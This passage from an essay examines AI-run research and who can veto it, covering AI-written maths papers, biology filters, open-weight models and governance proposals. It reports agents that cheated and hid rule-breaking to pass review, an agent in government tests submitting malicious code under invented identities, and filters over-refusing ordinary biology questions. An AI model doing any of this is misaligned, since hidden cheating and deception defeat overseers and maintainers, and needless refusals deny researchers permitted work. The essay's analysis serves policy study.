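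Critics closer to home also make the charge of monopoly. Alberto mentions some who saw Amodei's first essay as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares. Leading companies often gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and a limit on progress could protect them from being overtaken. Neither suspicion shows that the warnings are false. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading company to disclose that it had paused training because of rogue agents. Both companies spent money and time on repairs, which suggests they were sincere, but a sincere company can still propose a threshold that suits it.

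A law could reduce this danger by applying only to the most expensive training runs, which small companies cannot afford. It also matters who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. A company that can choose its inspectors may choose agreeable ones, though METR has been willing to publish awkward findings. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or organisations they license would carry out mandatory testing, so companies would not choose their own inspectors.

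## Research carried out by AI systems, and who could refuse it

The law Amodei proposes would control companies' research on AI. AI systems now do research themselves, in mathematics, biology and computer science, and someone who wants to stop such a project may have very few scientists to persuade.

### What the systems do and what people still choose

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it thought significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI did not release the prompts, and the MIT mathematician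 Andrew Sutherland would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can repeat the results with the model. A computer program has checked some of the proofs, but the rest may contain errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that several papers needed retraction or correction within days.

AI agents have also done alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a model for about half an hour and saw the score before trying again. Experienced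 researchers had offered ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods while the humans could not revise their ideas. More tellingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

According to Park on the news site Forkast, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published a paper in Science in August 2026 on complete, working viral genomes that AI models had designed. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. Scientists still chose which virus to imitate, made the DNA and tested it.

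People therefore set the question in all three cases. OpenAI's staff mostly used open problems that mathematicians had posed, and the alignment researchers chose the ten faults and the tests for them. AI systems now often choose the method, and companies want them to do more of the laboratory work. In January 2026 Anthropic advised scientists not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with regulators without them. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by June one of the company's sales executives was saying Claude could "run the work". That was a sales pitch, and the Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company has a laboratory near San Francisco and wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human help, but its head of life sciences says that automating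 laboratory work is still at a very early stage.

### What changes for a veto

Robert Pollack could object to Paul Berg's tumour-virus experiment in 1971 because Berg's graduate student had described it at a workshop. A scientist who uses AI agents to do the work may have no student who could mention it to anyone. An agent also has neither a career that it could damage by reporting its employer nor a licence that it could lose for obeying.

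This loss is easy to exaggerate, since about sixty people outside He Jiankui's study knew or suspected what he was planning and none of them alerted anyone who could stop him. Software at least leaves records, and when Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs, they found cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents had broken a rule and hidden it so that their method would pass review. The reviewer, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for each method and could reject it before it ran. It therefore had a working veto inside the research project, and it probably reads more carefully than a busy ethics committee. However, it enforces the rules of the people running the project, and a team can choose to leave it out.

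Outsiders can still refuse when an agent needs something from them. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to try to win a maintainer's approval. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code. The institute had switched off the usual safeguards, so the tests show what an agent may attempt without them, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

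Money is also less of an obstacle than it was. An agent in the alignment study cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing for the training itself, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 of computing. Some research still costs far more. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A funder can stop a project on that scale by refusing to pay for it, but cannot stop one that a scientist could pay for personally.

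AI systems can also do research almost anywhere. The scientists who grew part-human monkey embryos in Kunming needed a laboratory with monkeys, but someone putting a question to a model can stay at home and needs only a connection to a computer in a country that doesn't object to the research.

### Five places to refuse

| Who could refuse | Who authorised it to | Whom it answers to | How a researcher can avoid it |
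|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the model | Nobody outside; it owns the model and sets the terms of use | Its owners and customers, and regulators where a law applies | Disguise the question, or use another model |
| The computing provider | Nobody outside; it writes its own contracts | Its owners and customers, and the courts of its country | Rent from another provider, or buy computers |
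| The funder or employer | The researcher, by accepting the grant or job; for public money, also a legislature | Donors, owners or the government | Find other money, or do cheap work privately |
| The state | Its constitution and, in a democracy, its voters | Voters and courts | Do the work in another country |
| An international body | The states that join it | Those states | Work in a state that has not joined |

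A computing provider usually knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but not necessarily what they use it for. It could notice a job that costs millions, but hardly the half-hour on a single chip that each attempt in the alignment study needed.

The WHO committee's tools for overseeing genome editing depend on a researcher needing many separate people, any of whom can refuse. An AI company may own the model, fund the work, employ the researchers and own the laboratory, so it can make alone a decision that once needed four parties to agree. When OpenAI used its model to work on mathematics, no outside funder or university had to approve. Afterwards, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. OpenAI then helped to set up an independent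 advisory group of mathematicians, but the group advised on how to release the results, and the company did not follow all of its advice. The mathematicians had a good claim to be heard, since the large number of new proofs changes their working lives, but a much weaker claim to a veto, because a proof doesn't endanger anyone and nobody owns an open problem.

States have shown that they can act quickly against an AI company on their territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The government was concerned about hacking, but the order also stopped any biologist, chemist or mathematician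 who was using the models. That included Americans, whom the government had not meant to stop, and foreign scientists, who had no vote in US elections.

The same government has chosen not to restrict most computational research on pathogens, and its 2026 policy leaves that research eligible for federal money. Other states have less control over American models. Anthropic did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 weeks earlier. Britain can regulate what companies sell to British users, but it needed Anthropic's consent to test the model before release.

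International bodies have the least power. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons, whether or not they use AI, but it has no inspectors. A WHO convention would bind only the states that accepted it.

### The veto that companies already use

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 but blocked almost all questions about biology. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks what people ask and what the model produces. If it detects a restricted subject, a weaker model takes over. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company treated certain requests about hacking and chemistry the same way, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 with some of the restrictions lifted.

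Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons for the broad block. The first is that the company's tests suggested Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and harmful requests often look like ordinary medicine. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, so a question about such a toxin could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning a poisoning. The second is that a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad block let Anthropic sell the model sooner and gave users in other fields earlier access, but most of the burden fell on biologists.

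Users complained loudly when filters stopped AI models from answering ordinary biology questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects examples, including one from the physician Derya Unutmaz, who could not get an answer about the main unsolved questions in cancer research. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the biologist Bede Constantinides recalls a week when an Opus model would not discuss the structure of DNA but talked freely about the genomes of dangerous viruses. If that is typical, the filtering inconvenienced honest users while doing little to prevent misuse.

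In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules after consulting experts inside and outside the company. In its own tests, the new rules sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. The complaints evidently had some effect, but like other customer complaints, they did not entitle anyone to a ruling on whether a particular refusal had been a mistake.

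Professionals can apply for wider access instead. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, which must prove their identity and describe a research purpose consistent with their mission. They may use the service only for approved purposes and must report any misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company says its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its specialised biology model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

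Anthropic has similar programmes for life scientists and security teams, and its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted organisations. Scientists who receive its rare-disease grants "may be eligible for exemptions" from the biology filter. Anthropic has also been working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models. The US government therefore already helps decide which scientists get the best tools, through a partnership with a company rather than a law that scientists could read and contest.

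A company surely has the right to turn a customer away, much as a scientist may refuse to join an experiment, but that doesn't give it a right to decide for everyone which biology is too dangerous. AI companies also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic used Mythos in its own research on protein design while, as it says in *Claude accelerates protein design*, life-science research tasks were still blocked in its most capable model. It can supervise its own staff more closely than outside users, which is a decent reason for the difference. But it has bought a biotechnology company for about $400 million in stock, so some of the scientists it turns away may be its competitors. An outside body that reviewed refusals would protect those scientists, and would protect Anthropic from the suspicion that it was refusing them because they were competitors.

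### Models that no company can block

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that other people can run it on their own computers. Before publication, the developer can train the model to refuse certain questions. Users can often remove that training, and afterwards no provider can refuse those questions on the developer's behalf.

Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick tested what this means for an ordinary scientist. Quick asked AI models how saponin, a soap-like chemical, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove a patient's own DNA from a sample, which makes an infecting microbe easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 blocked the question as a biosecurity risk, but four open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered it. Quick, an expert on the method, scored the two best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus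 5's at 75%. One of those two open-weight answers cost five cents, and the whole comparison cost $4.59. The test used one question on a harmless subject and one judge, so it is weak evidence on whether open models could help to make a weapon. But it does show that a refusal may only send the researcher to another supplier.

Open models still lag on broader tests. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open model. Twelve points are hard to convert into months, but the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so Amodei's estimate of the American lead gives another way to judge the delay. If his estimate is right, a refusal by the best American company withholds its newest abilities for perhaps a year, or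 less if a rival company offers them sooner.

A year's delay could help a lot, because companies that sell DNA could improve their checks on orders and governments could prepare vaccines. The AI system's refusal then works as a moratorium that ends when a good enough open model comes out, whether or not anyone has used the time.

### A plan that crosses four countries

Suppose a firm in country A wants to offer parents a heritable edit that lowers their children's cholesterol. It asks a model made by a company in country B to choose the edit, predict unwanted changes to the DNA and write laboratory instructions. The model runs in a data centre in country C, and a clinic in country D will edit the embryos and start the pregnancies. A forbids this on its territory, B leaves the matter to its companies, and neither C nor D has a rule.

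| Country | What happens there | What could stop the plan | The firm's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The directors raise money and find customers | A law against organising such pregnancies anywhere | Move the company before starting |
| B | A company maintains the model | The company's filter, or an order from the government | Use another model |
| C | Computers produce the plan | A duty on data centres to check their customers | Rent elsewhere, or buy computers |
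| D | Embryologists edit the embryos and a doctor transfers them | A ban, or a licence that the clinic does not get | Find a clinic in another country |

If the filter in B blocks the request, the firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers in A, so B and C have no part in the plan. Even without open models, the firm could try several companies. If it tried five models, each with an independent 80% chance of blocking the request, the chance that all five would block it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves the firm about a 67% chance of getting its plan.

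It cannot replace the clinic so easily. If D has the only doctors willing to do the transfer, D can stop the pregnancies on its own by refusing a licence. D also has the clearest right to decide what its doctors do. But the children will probably grow up in A, where the parents live, so A has a better claim to speak for them but less power to protect them. A law against foreign procedures, which some countries have tried for surrogacy, would help A a little, mainly because it would apply to the directors.

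B and C have a much weaker claim. Hardly any of their residents would be affected, and a country isn't entitled to decide which children are born elsewhere just because one of its companies' computers did some of the planning. B and C have good reason to refuse to help, but that doesn't give them a right to forbid the research.

The example would be different if the firm wanted a mathematical proof or a better method of training AI. That research needs no clinic, patient or shipment of DNA, so the firm could finish it on its own computers, and D would no longer be involved either. Only A would remain, and it would have to find out what was happening in an office. AI therefore weakens vetoes most over research whose product is information. Experiments on bodies and living organisms still need a place, materials and people to do the physical work, at least until robots do more of it, and even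 then somebody has to own the robots.

### Proposals for a public authority

Several recent proposals would move at least some of these decisions from companies to a wider authority. The law Amodei outlined in November amounts to licensing. In 2025, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues suggested an independent authority for risky life-sciences research. Such a body could also write the list of biological requests that AI companies must block, and hear appeals from scientists. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that companies use to train models (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want an agreement led by the United States and China. A citizens' panel, like the assembly Dryzek and colleagues proposed for genome editing, could decide how much risk to accept.

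| Proposal | Who decides, and by what right | Who may be left out | Who is bound | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | An agency, under a law | Users and people at risk abroad | Companies that train or sell models in the country | Until open or foreign models catch up |
| A public list of refusals | An independent authority, under a law | Patients who might gain from blocked research | AI companies in the country | Poorly for questions that open models can answer |
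| Controls on training data | Whoever holds the data, or their funder, through conditions of use | Small laboratories that need the data | People who get the data from those holders | Better for new data than for data already public |
| A citizens' panel | People chosen by lot, who all had an equal chance of selection | People outside the area it draws from | Nobody, unless a government adopts its advice | Depends on the government |
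| A treaty | The member states, by consent | Peoples whose governments stay out or ignore them | The members | Only with inspections and few hold-outs |

A licence applies to a model, and one model can help with both a vaccine and a weapon. Licensing would therefore not replace the list of refusals, although a licence could require one.

A public list would let scientists see the rules and argue about them. It would also show a would-be poisoner which subjects matter and how to word a question to avoid the filter. The authority could publish the general categories and its decisions on appeals while keeping the detailed tests secret. Revising the rules quickly would be harder. Anthropic revised its rules within two months of releasing Fable 5, whereas the NIH took years to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines. A scientist whom one company wrongly refuses can now try another, but with a single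 list every company would have to repeat the authority's mistakes. Appeals would need a short deadline and a panel member who understands the experiment.

Unlike the other national measures, controls on data act before a model exists, so they could limit open-weight models too. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models used to design the viruses, left the genomes of viruses that infect people and animals out of its training data. But anyone who has those genomes can train an open model further on them, and many of them are already in public databases. Tighter controls would also burden the vaccine researchers who need the data most.

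A citizens' panel could not rule on individual requests because they arrive by the million. It could decide questions of principle, such as whether to refuse ten honest virologists in order to stop one dishonest one. The board in Cambridge handled a comparable question well in 1976. But most of the people who would die in a pandemic live in other countries and would not be represented on a national panel.

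The treaty would come closest to binding everyone. Governments could probably check compliance with its cap on the size of training runs, because a very large data centre is difficult to hide. The cap would do much less to limit how people use models that already exist, because inspectors are unlikely to find $960 worth of computing.
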